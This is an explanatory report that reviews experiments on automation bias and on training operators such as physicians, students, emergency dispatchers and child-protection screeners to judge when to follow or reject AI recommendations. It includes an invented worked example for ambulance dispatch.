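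Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so most of those given flawed advice could have been misled by it.

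But the trial can't show that the training failed, because it had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost more points to the same errors, in which case the course would appear to have helped. Another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also enrolled only physicians with AI training.

The gap also reflects more than automation bias, because on the three altered cases one group got good advice and the other got bad advice. Suppose physicians would score 75% on such cases working alone and 90% with good advice. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still score 15 points less than a colleague with good advice. To separate the harm of wrong advice from the missing benefit of right advice, the trial would have needed a third group working without ChatGPT.

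A follow-up trial kept the training the same and changed what physicians saw. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the course had evidently left room for improvement. Because the physicians got both cues together, the trial doesn't show whether the benchmark figure or the case-by-case rating made the difference.

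#### A lesson that increased under-reliance

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, did include a comparison group. In October 2024, they randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer lesson that also covered how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, half of which were wrong.

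| | Brief introduction | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |

Students who read the lesson rejected correct advice almost twice as often as the others, 36.8% of the time against 19.1% (p = 0.025). They also followed wrong advice 7 percentage points less often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious of all the advice. The gap between how often they followed correct and wrong advice narrowed from 25 points to about 14, and it would have widened if they had become better at telling the two apart.

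This kind of suspicion would do more harm if the tool were more accurate. If 90 out of 100 recommendations were right and students behaved as they did in the experiment, those who hadn't had the lesson would correctly follow or reject 77 of them, while those who had would do so for only 62.

With 36 students, the estimates are rough, and the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise. Students also spent only 3.4 minutes longer on the lesson than the others spent on the introduction. Puppart and Aru excluded five more students who finished the lesson in under 30 seconds. A service that emails its staff a guidance note can expect some of them to rush through it too.

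Doubting the advice also does little for someone who can't do the task. Across both groups, students rejected wrong advice 69 times but then chose the right answer only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. A dispatcher who overrules a poor recommendation likewise has to make a better decision, which takes skills that a course on AI doesn't teach, such as recognising a stroke.

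A short text worked better in a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by Puppart and Aru. People relied less on a model when they should not have after reading that it was less accurate on unfamiliar data. The text described a specific weakness they could look for, whereas a general lesson on AI gives people reason to doubt any answer.

#### A workshop with practice

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, combined explanation with practice. At a French school, pupils mostly aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the prompts left out information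 the chatbot needed.

Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who hadn't. The two groups accepted similar shares of the complete prompts (74.4% and 79.2%, a difference that could be chance), so the workshop pupils had not just become more suspicious of every prompt. After accepting an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 points out of 20 compared with 10.3.

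This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's because the school assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The 76 who remained may therefore have differed from the 40 in the comparison group from the start. Accepting a poor prompt also differs from accepting wrong advice. Still, the workshop taught pupils to ask again when an answer looked inadequate, a habit that would also help a dispatcher who doubts an alert.

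Pupils' questionnaire answers about their attitudes to AI and their own thinking habits did not predict how they behaved or how well they did. In the Estonian experiment, students who read the lesson felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but then rejected more of its correct answers. Trainers therefore cannot tell from feedback forms at the end of a course whether it worked.

### Warnings that the software can be wrong

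A warning takes seconds to read, so it would be the quickest remedy if it worked. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors looking for an invented disease in images of tissue, and only had to judge whether there were more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 images. Ten of these were of one kind with a narrow majority, and the AI mislabelled all ten. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

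The table shows how often they misclassified the kind of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over its two versions of the task.

| | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** (175 students) | | |
| No information | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| **Experiment 2** (198 people online) | | |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
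| General warning | 17% | 14% |
| **Experiment 3** (243 people online) | | |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning | 32% | 15% |
| General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer than half as many of these errors as those who read nothing about accuracy. The difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the assisted phase, when uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more. The wording that stressed errors did not differ significantly in effect from the one that stressed accuracy, though Vicente and Matute may be right to conclude that stressing errors works better.

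In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased cut errors by about two-fifths. The third experiment used the same warning and task, but errors made with the AI on fell by less than a tenth, which could be chance. People who worked without the AI made hardly any of these errors, so both assisted groups would have done much better by ignoring the AI.

The warning may have helped after the AI was switched off. People who had followed the AI's mistakes tended to keep making them. In the third experiment, unwarned people still did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant at this stage either, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is suggestive at best.

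More than 80% of the assisted participants in the third experiment said they had noticed errors. They estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 16.7%, yet followed about a third of its wrong recommendations. An operator can know how often software errs without being able to identify which recommendations are wrong.

These experiments also could not show much under-reliance. Counting cells was so easy that participants hardly needed the AI's help, so they lost nothing by distrusting it. The maths puzzles were harder, and students who became more suspicious rejected correct answers they could have used.

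Telling people to question every recommendation did not help in two experiments in Peters and Scharlau's *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025). Participants sorted geometric shapes or judged whether images were real or AI-generated, with advice that became less accurate partway through. According to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, the instruction hardly changed how people used the advice and tended to make their performance worse. People noticed the decline without being told to look for it. They trusted the advice less as it worsened, and their trust did not fully return when the advice improved.

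A service should still tell operators a tool's error rate, but it shouldn't count that sentence as training.

### Practice on failures in a simulated spacecraft

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared being told about failures with experiencing them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students ran a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The analysis covered 23 of them because one didn't follow the instructions.

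The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits, but valves sometimes leaked and sensors failed. When an automated aid detected a fault, it sounded an alarm, named the cause and proposed a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed visible for only ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had to record a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at random. Like dispatchers, they had to find time to check the software while doing other work.

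Students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. In the second session they trained with the aid on ten faults, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail and that they should check it. The aid detected all ten faults for half of the students but missed two for the other half. The students in this second group also recorded each fault they noticed and got feedback after every 20-minute unit, so they knew that the aid had missed some.

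The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Told about failures | Told, and practised on missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission errors at the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

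The percentages at the first miss correspond to 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11. Although the groups were small, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 experiments. Most of the students who received only the warning were unprepared for the miss.

By the second miss, the difference had almost disappeared, apparently because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first. In this experiment, training therefore helped mainly with the first fault, which is still worthwhile if that fault can kill someone. Dispatchers will also learn more slowly from experience than the students did in the simulator, where an overlooked fault soon drove the readings out of range. If both the software and the dispatcher miss a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher may never learn that there should have been an alert.

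#### Each kind of error needs its own practice

Practice on missed faults did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. At the last fault, 74% of all students ordered the wrong repair that the aid proposed, with almost no difference between the groups. This comparison is limited because both groups had by then met missed faults during the test. The first nine faults provide better evidence because the aid had not yet made any errors in the test. During these faults, students who had practised on misses watched the system more closely when no alarm was showing, but once an alarm came they checked its diagnosis no more thoroughly than the others. On average, students looked at 60% of the readings they needed to verify it.

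An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), summarised by Bahner and colleagues, found the reverse. Students who met wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard about failures, but they did not watch the system any more closely when no alarm was showing. This second finding was exploratory, but in both experiments students learned to distrust the function that had failed and went on trusting the other.

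Trainers should therefore include practice cases for every kind of error that a tool can make. For cardiac arrest software, that means arrests with no alert as well as false alerts. For a tool that ranks patients, it means cases where the wrong patient comes first. If a tool also summarises calls, some practice summaries should have an invented or missing detail.

Training need not spend equal time on each kind of error. Copenhagen's dispatchers saw false alerts constantly and hardly needed training on them. Cardiac arrests without an alert were rarer, and nothing on the screen showed that the system had missed them, so practice on those would probably have taught dispatchers more. Practice on true alerts that they were inclined to dismiss might also have helped.

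#### One wrong diagnosis

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested how a single failure affected 88 students. They used a newer version of the simulation, in which the aid also carried out the repair once the student approved its diagnosis. Before starting, every student had passed a test in finding faults by hand and had read that the aid was reliable but not perfect. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before a final wrong diagnosis.

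Of the 44 students who had not encountered a failure before, 9 (20.4%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%). Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference.

In the group with the longer session, one early failure sharply reduced students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. These students still checked almost everything throughout the session, looking at 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% for students who hadn't experienced a failure. A trainer who measured only trust would have wrongly thought that the lesson was wearing off.

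Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 6 hadn't checked every reading they needed. The other 5 had, but 4 of them couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The finding suggests that a trainer should ask people what the evidence showed as well as whether they checked it. In a practice call, for example, a dispatcher could state how the caller described the breathing before accepting or rejecting the alert.

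### Can training prevent automation bias?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias occurs in novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, which here means watching or checking an automated system too little. Complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

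Manzey had helped run the Berlin experiments, two of which were published before the review, so its conclusion can hardly mean that training has no effect. The review and the experiments conflict less if *prevent* means eliminate. After practice on missed faults, 2 students in 11 still overlooked the first one, and 2 in 44 followed a wrong diagnosis after an earlier failure. A service that handles thousands of calls can't ignore either error rate.

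The Berlin results support the review's conclusion about instructions. Every student had heard that the aid could fail, but most of those who had received only this warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. The later experiments on warnings give little reason to change that conclusion.

*Practice* can also mean either ordinary use of an aid or training on its failures. Using an aid that nearly always works gives people more reasons to stop checking it, so hours of ordinary use would not be expected to cure complacency. The Berlin students practised on failures and found out that they had missed the aid's errors. Their results are compatible with the view that ordinary use doesn't help.

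There is still disagreement about how far the benefit extends. The review covers experts, whereas the Berlin participants were students who encountered the errors at most a few hours after their training or first failure. None of the experiments discussed here shows that practice on errors protects experienced dispatchers, or that the protection lasts a month. The review's account of attention is another reason for caution, because training doesn't reduce the number of things a dispatcher has to do at once. Practice on errors can probably reduce automation bias for a while, but nobody has measured by how much in a control room.

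### The risk of too much suspicion

Practice on errors might also make operators reject good advice. The Berlin experiments provide little evidence on this, because Bahner and Reichenbach counted how often students checked the aid and how often they followed it when it was wrong, but did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses.

Doubting the advice also carried unusually little risk in the simulation. A student who doubted a diagnosis could settle the question by clicking on the readings, so more doubt led to more checking. A dispatcher who doubts a cardiac arrest alert can ask another question, but a frightened bystander's answer may not settle it, so more doubt may only lead to more dismissed alerts. The Estonian students were in a similar position if they couldn't solve the puzzles themselves, and they rejected more correct advice after their lesson.

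Practice cases should therefore contain enough evidence for the operator to catch the error. For instance, the software might give no alert although the caller mentions occasional gasps, or rank a patient low although the nurse's notes describe a sudden change. If nothing in the case could have revealed the mistake, operators can learn only to trust the software less. Where possible, the errors should also come from the tool's own record. In Copenhagen, that would include the kinds of call linked to missed cardiac arrests, such as those with a language barrier. Teaching operators to recognise where the tool is weak does more than showing them a few failures.

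The errors should not be obvious. Puppart and Aru chose four wrong answers that looked trustworthy but contained mistakes a careful reader could find, and students accepted them about half the time. An absurd recommendation would have shown only whether students were paying attention.

### Mixing right and wrong cases

A practice session needs to include correct advice as well as wrong advice, so that operators can practise accepting the software's corrections and the service can check whether they do. The useful cases are again those in which the operator's first judgment differs from the advice.

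At a tool's natural error rate, the advice is wrong in few practice cases. The table shows how many useful cases to expect for each operator in an invented session of 40 cases, each with two possible answers. It assumes that operators are right 70% of the time on their own and that the tool's errors are unrelated to theirs.

| Cases with wrong advice | First judgment right, advice wrong | First judgment wrong, advice right |
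|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 (10%) | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 12 of 40 (30%) | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 20 of 40 (50%) | 14.0 | 6.0 |

With four wrong recommendations, the session hardly tests over-reliance. With 20, it has fewer cases that test under-reliance, and operators who notice how bad the advice is may sensibly stop using it. The two kinds balance at 12, when the share of wrong advice equals the operators' own error rate. This holds generally. If operators are right with probability $a$ and the advice is wrong with probability $w$, the two kinds of case occur equally often when

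$$w\,a = (1 - w)(1 - a), \quad \text{that is, when } w = 1 - a$$

If operators are already right 95% of the time, the balanced session of 40 cases would give each operator only two useful cases of each kind, so the trainer should choose harder cases. Pooling a team's results also helps, because twenty operators who are right 70% of the time would together produce about 168 decisions of each kind in the balanced session.

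The drawback is that 30% of the advice is wrong in the practice session, while the live tool may be wrong only 10% of the time. Operators could return to work thinking the tool is less reliable than it is. The trainer should say beforehand that the session contains extra errors, give the tool's real error rate, and repeat both at the end.

#### The order of the cases

A session that opens with a long run of successes may teach people to stop checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.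 The opening run closely resembles a vendor's demonstration in which everything works, but all the radiologists saw it, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to these drops.

Opening with an error is also risky, because experts who saw an image classifier's mistakes early on trusted it less throughout. The Berlin students regained their trust after about 20 correct diagnoses but kept checking. A sensible compromise would be to start with a few correct cases, scatter errors among the next ones, and finish with 20 or more cases at the tool's real error rate. No one has tested this order with dispatchers or police officers.

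Soon after each case, the trainer should tell operators the right answer and whether they or the software reached it first. The trainer should also keep some cases back for a test without feedback. These cases should have the same mix of errors but different callers and incidents, so that operators can't pass by remembering the answers.

The service also needs an untrained comparison group, which the physician trial lacked, to find out whether the training worked. It can train a randomly chosen half of its operators first, test everyone on the same new cases, and then train the rest. If the trained half rejects more wrong advice than the untrained half but also more right advice, the course has mostly taught operators to distrust the advice, and the service should change the training cases before the second half takes the course.

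## Teaching operators where the system is strong and weak

Onboarding is training that shows operators, before they first use a system, when it tends to be right or wrong. Practice on errors can make operators check advice more carefully, but it doesn't show them which advice most needs checking. A dispatcher who knows that the software does badly on calls made through an interpreter can slow down on those calls and accept its advice more readily on others. Good onboarding should therefore reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

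### Lessons from chosen examples

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) starts from the idea that people judge a new case by recalling similar ones. If so, a few well-chosen examples could teach them when to rely on an AI. The researchers used a program to pick these examples one at a time. At each step, it looked for the example and surrounding group of similar cases that would prevent the most errors if the learner made the same choice about relying on the AI for the whole group.

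They tried this on 150 people recruited online, split into three groups of 50, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. The taught group worked through nine examples. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and the words most typical of that group of questions. They then wrote a rule in their own words. A correct rule would be that the AI was good, or bad, at a topic such as music.

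Only 25 of the 50 worked out the right rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. With a rival way of choosing and presenting examples, 14 of 50 found the right rules.

Everyone then answered 15 new questions, and each answer was scored by how closely its words matched the correct answer. The taught group averaged 58.2 out of 100 and the untaught group 57.6, so the lessons made no difference overall. The comparison put the taught group at a disadvantage, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Within the taught group, people who had found the right rules averaged 62.8, and the rest averaged 53.5. But careful people may be better at both finding rules and answering questions, so the rules may not have caused that gap.

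Even people who had written the right rules often didn't apply them. They scored 53% on the questions they handed to the AI. They would have scored about 47% by handing over questions at random, because the AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions. Following their rules would have brought them close to 100% on the topics they had studied.

A real tool's errors rarely follow such a neat pattern, which would make the rules harder to work out. About a third of the reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also used a simulated AI.

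### Finding the rules in data

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a method that uses records of how people work with a specific AI to find rules for when to rely on it. The method then teaches people those rules directly instead of leaving them to guess.

1. **Collect cases.** People answer cases with known answers, both alone and with the AI's advice, and the researchers record when they rely on it. The AI must not have learned from the same cases, or it will look more accurate than it is.
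2. **Find regions.** A program places similar cases close together and searches for clusters, called regions, in which people would do better if they used the advice differently. Each region must be large enough to be worth a lesson, and most of its cases must call for the same choice, either using the AI's answer or ignoring it.
3. **Describe each region.** A language model reads 15 examples from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a description. The program then looks for an outside case that fits the description and an inside case that doesn't, and the model revises its text. In one example, the first description of a set of night-time motorway images failed to mention that the roads were empty. A counterexample showing a busy city street led to a better one.
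4. **Teach the rules.** Learners first see a card with the AI's purpose, training data and accuracy. For each region they then answer one case with the AI's advice, find out whether they and the AI were right, and see the rule, the accuracy of people and AI in that region, and more examples. They repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The search in the second step looks for the rules that would prevent the most mistakes. For a region $N$, the gain from a rule is

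$$\text{Gain}(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \left[\text{loss}_i(\text{usual behaviour}) - \text{loss}_i(\text{following the rule})\right]$$

If a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, a rule's gain is the number of mistakes people now make in the region minus the number they would make by following the rule. A region where the AI often errs produces no gain if people already ignore the AI's advice there. A service can assign a larger loss to a missed cardiac arrest than to an unnecessary ambulance, so that the search ranks rules that save lives above those that only avoid unnecessary journeys.

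A rule is useful only if operators can tell that it applies before they decide. The card in the traffic-light experiment described below listed the AI's accuracy as 86% on images with no traffic lights and 62% on images with one to four. Someone who knew which kind of image they had would already have known the answer. Dispatchers have the same problem with a rule about strokes, but they can use a rule about calls with an interpreter because they know from the start whether one is on the line.

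### Traffic lights and knowledge questions

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, again with people recruited online. In one, participants judged whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. Each condition had 50 people, and each person judged 20 images. In the other task, participants answered 15 multiple-choice knowledge questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. Everyone saw the card, so the comparison measures what the lessons added. Some participants also saw the relevant rule on screen during the test.

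| Share of right answers | Traffic lights | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, rules on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and rules on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 9 points; p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Only people who had taken the lessons did better than both people alone and the AI alone.

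It is less certain that the written rules produced the gain. Another group practised on examples from a different region-finding method and were told whether they and the AI were right, but saw no rules. They scored 80.4%, which Mozannar and colleagues point out was not significantly better than having no lessons. But it was only 2.2 points below the group that learned the rules, a difference that could easily be chance. Practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit.

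Showing the rules during the test did not clearly help either. In the traffic-light task, people who had taken the lessons pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 66.5% of images when the rules were on screen and 25.5% when they were not, but they were no more accurate with the rules. On the knowledge questions, showing the rules to people who had not taken the lessons added about six seconds per question, and accuracy was 5 points lower, though that could be chance (corrected p = 0.10). A service that has to choose should teach the rules beforehand rather than show them on screen.

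The lessons had no effect on the knowledge questions. The researchers attribute this to the AI's 20-point lead over people and to its written explanations, which often contained signs of doubt and so already gave readers reason to distrust some wrong answers. The lead matters because, although even a much weaker person will be right on some questions that the AI gets wrong, a rule to ignore the AI applies to a whole region of questions. It helps only in regions where people are more accurate than the AI on average.

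### What stronger models change

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and models have improved enormously since the experiment. In many tasks, the tool will now outperform operators by at least as much as GPT-3.5 outperformed the participants. Fewer kinds of cases will then justify a rule to ignore the advice, and following it becomes a sensible default. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes this pattern in a tutoring task, where people without tutoring experience followed the AI more than experienced tutors did. The inexperienced group was more accurate overall but also accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions. With a strong tool, experts may therefore have more to learn about when to defer to it, and all operators need to know where its advice is unreliable.

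The remaining exceptions can still matter. Suppose a tool is right on 97% of all calls but on only 70% of one type, which makes up 5% of calls. Dispatchers working alone are right on 85% of that type. In 1,000 calls, dispatchers who followed all the advice would make 30 mistakes, 15 of them on the 50 calls of that type. If they learned to decide those calls themselves, they would avoid seven or eight mistakes, a quarter of the total.

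Finding such an exception takes a lot of data. The service would need about 120 calls of this type for an 80% chance of detecting that dispatchers do better than the tool, which means collecting about 2,400 calls in all. It would need more if it didn't know in advance which type to examine, because a search through many types will turn up some apparent weaknesses by chance. It should therefore check each rule on new cases before teaching it.

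Some exceptions may not show up in the data at all. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system that assigns each case to either a person or a model needs detailed knowledge of where each does better. The more expert the person, the more detailed this knowledge has to be, and it becomes unattainable when the person relies on information the system can't observe. A search for regions has the same problem. If dispatchers do better because they hear panic in a caller's voice, and the records contain only transcripts, the search will miss at least part of that advantage.

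### An invented example for dispatchers

The figures below are invented. A service has software that recommends either an ambulance or the nurse line. In practice sessions, its dispatchers decide 1,000 past calls with known outcomes, some with the software's advice and some without.

| Type of call | Calls | Dispatchers alone | Software alone | Dispatchers with advice | Rule taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
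| Breathing difficulty, no interpreter | 200 | 75% | 92% | 80% | Follow the advice unless you know a fact that the software lacks |
| Any call through an interpreter | 100 | 80% | 60% | 70% | If the advice is the nurse line, set it aside and decide for yourself |
| Chest pain, no interpreter | 300 | 86% | 88% | 89% | No special rule |
| Falls, no interpreter | 400 | 90% | 89% | 91% | No special rule |

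On calls about breathing difficulty, dispatchers with advice make 40 mistakes and the software makes 16, so always following the software would prevent 24 mistakes. On interpreter calls, dispatchers make 30 mistakes with the advice and 20 without it, so ignoring it would prevent 10. If dispatchers applied both rules perfectly, they would make 895 right decisions instead of 861. The software alone would make 864.

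The interpreter rule covers only nurse-line advice because the service also grouped the interpreter calls by what the software recommended. The software recommended an ambulance on 40 of these calls and was right on 32 (80%). It recommended the nurse line on the other 60 and was right on only 28 (47%). Dispatchers alone were right on 80% of both groups. A simpler rule to ignore the software on every interpreter call would therefore gain nothing when it recommended an ambulance, and might lead a dispatcher to dismiss a correct warning.

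There is no rule for chest pain or falls because dispatchers who see the software's advice already do slightly better on those calls than dispatchers or the software alone. A rule to follow the software on chest pain would worsen their performance, even though the software does better than unaided dispatchers on those calls.

To teach the interpreter rule, a trainer could play a call in which a man describes his mother's stomach pain through an interpreter, who mentions in passing that she fainted. The software recommends the nurse line. The dispatcher decides, learns that the woman was bleeding internally, and only then sees the rule and the figures that support it. The next calls should include some interpreted calls for which the nurse line was right, so that dispatchers don't start sending an ambulance to all of them, and a similar complaint without an interpreter, to show when the rule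 doesn't apply. Half of the learners in the 2021 experiment failed to find the rule from examples, so the trainer should state it.

These figures describe one version of the software, and the service would have to measure them again after an update.

### Learning to correct a confidence score

A tool's confidence score can be misleading in a consistent way, for example too high on every call. Operators could learn to correct for this, just as people learn that a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether they do.

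The 200 online participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help. The AI was right half the time. Each participant completed 50 rounds in about nine minutes.

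Each of the four groups saw a different kind of confidence score. The best policy was to accept answers with a stated confidence above 50% for the standard score, above 75% for the overconfident AI, and above 25% for the underconfident AI. The fourth group saw a reversed score, where low confidence meant the AI was probably right.

| Share of right judgments | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
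| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people given scores that were too high or too low did as well as those given the standard score. But 44% of those given the reversed score were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a model of how people translate a stated confidence $c$ into their own estimate $v$ that the AI is right:

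$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is a person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is the weight they give to its score. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ takes the score at face value. Participants were too trusting at first and treated a stated 50% as about 65%. Correcting for an overconfident AI mainly required lowering $b$, which they did. Correcting for a reversed score required a negative $w$. Participants who succeeded at this reached an average $w$ of −2.15, while those who failed ended at 0.01, having in effect learned to ignore the score but not to reverse it.

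The setting made learning easy. Participants got immediate feedback in every round, and the scores separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect observer would have been right 97% of the time. Participants also had no judgment of their own to weigh against the AI's. Nobody tested whether they remembered the lesson a week later. Sweden's dispatchers lacked such immediate feedback, so they may never have learned to treat their red and orange markings differently.

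A trainer can supply the missing feedback by taking operators through about 50 short past cases in one sitting, each with the tool's score and the outcome. That may be enough for operators to learn to adjust for a score that is consistently too high or too low. If the tool makes more errors at higher confidence scores on some type of call, the service should hide the score on those calls until the developer has fixed it.

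### When the right answer is late or disputed

Everything described so far depends on trainers knowing the right answer, and in child protection they often don't. A screener on an American hotline hears that a child may be at risk and decides whether to send an investigator. If nobody visits, the agency may never learn what was happening in the home. Some agencies give screeners a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be taken into care within two years. Even if the score predicted that perfectly, the screener still wouldn't know whether a visit today would help.

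*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different aim for training, *critical use*, which means weighing a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. A trainer can then assess how someone reached a decision without knowing whether it was correct. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reported that screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used a screening tool since 2016, had few or no opportunities to learn about the tool or how to work with it.

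In a randomised online experiment, Kawakami and colleagues had novices practise screening child maltreatment cases with AI predictions. The cases came faster than they would on the job, and mistakes harmed nobody. With practice, the novices' patterns of disagreement with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers. Their written reasons showed that they used the story in each case, which was not available to the model, to learn when to rely on its prediction.

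Training novices to decide more like experienced workers may not improve their decisions. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior workers at a child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior workers to order an investigation, even for cases with the same score and similar features. Junior workers' decisions followed the scores more closely. A novice who learns to disagree with the score as senior workers do may have picked up their insight, their caution or their habits. The participants in the training experiment were also novices in a low-stakes exercise, so it does not show how working screeners would respond to the same training.

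There is better evidence that workers' judgment can usefully supplement a score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline where the tool sometimes showed the wrong risk score. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a field trial that measured what happened to the children. For 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly varied whether teams of social workers in a Colorado county could see a risk score. The score drew mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and ignored the current allegation. Before the trial, workers studied examples that showed this. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would probably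 get a low score, yet state law required an investigation. Teams were also not supposed to investigate a new allegation that did not amount to abuse or neglect, even if the child had a long history and so probably a high score.

Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell slightly (by 0.05 standard deviations, p = 0.046). Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to talk more about what had changed in the family, which a score built on history leaves out.

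The trial does not show that the training caused this, because the same trained workers decided both with and without the score. The comparison measures what the score added for people who had already learned its limits. They also decided in teams of about five, which may have helped. A 2026 paper on a similar risk score in a large county in the western United States describes mixed effects across studies of such tools, including closer surveillance of low-income families.

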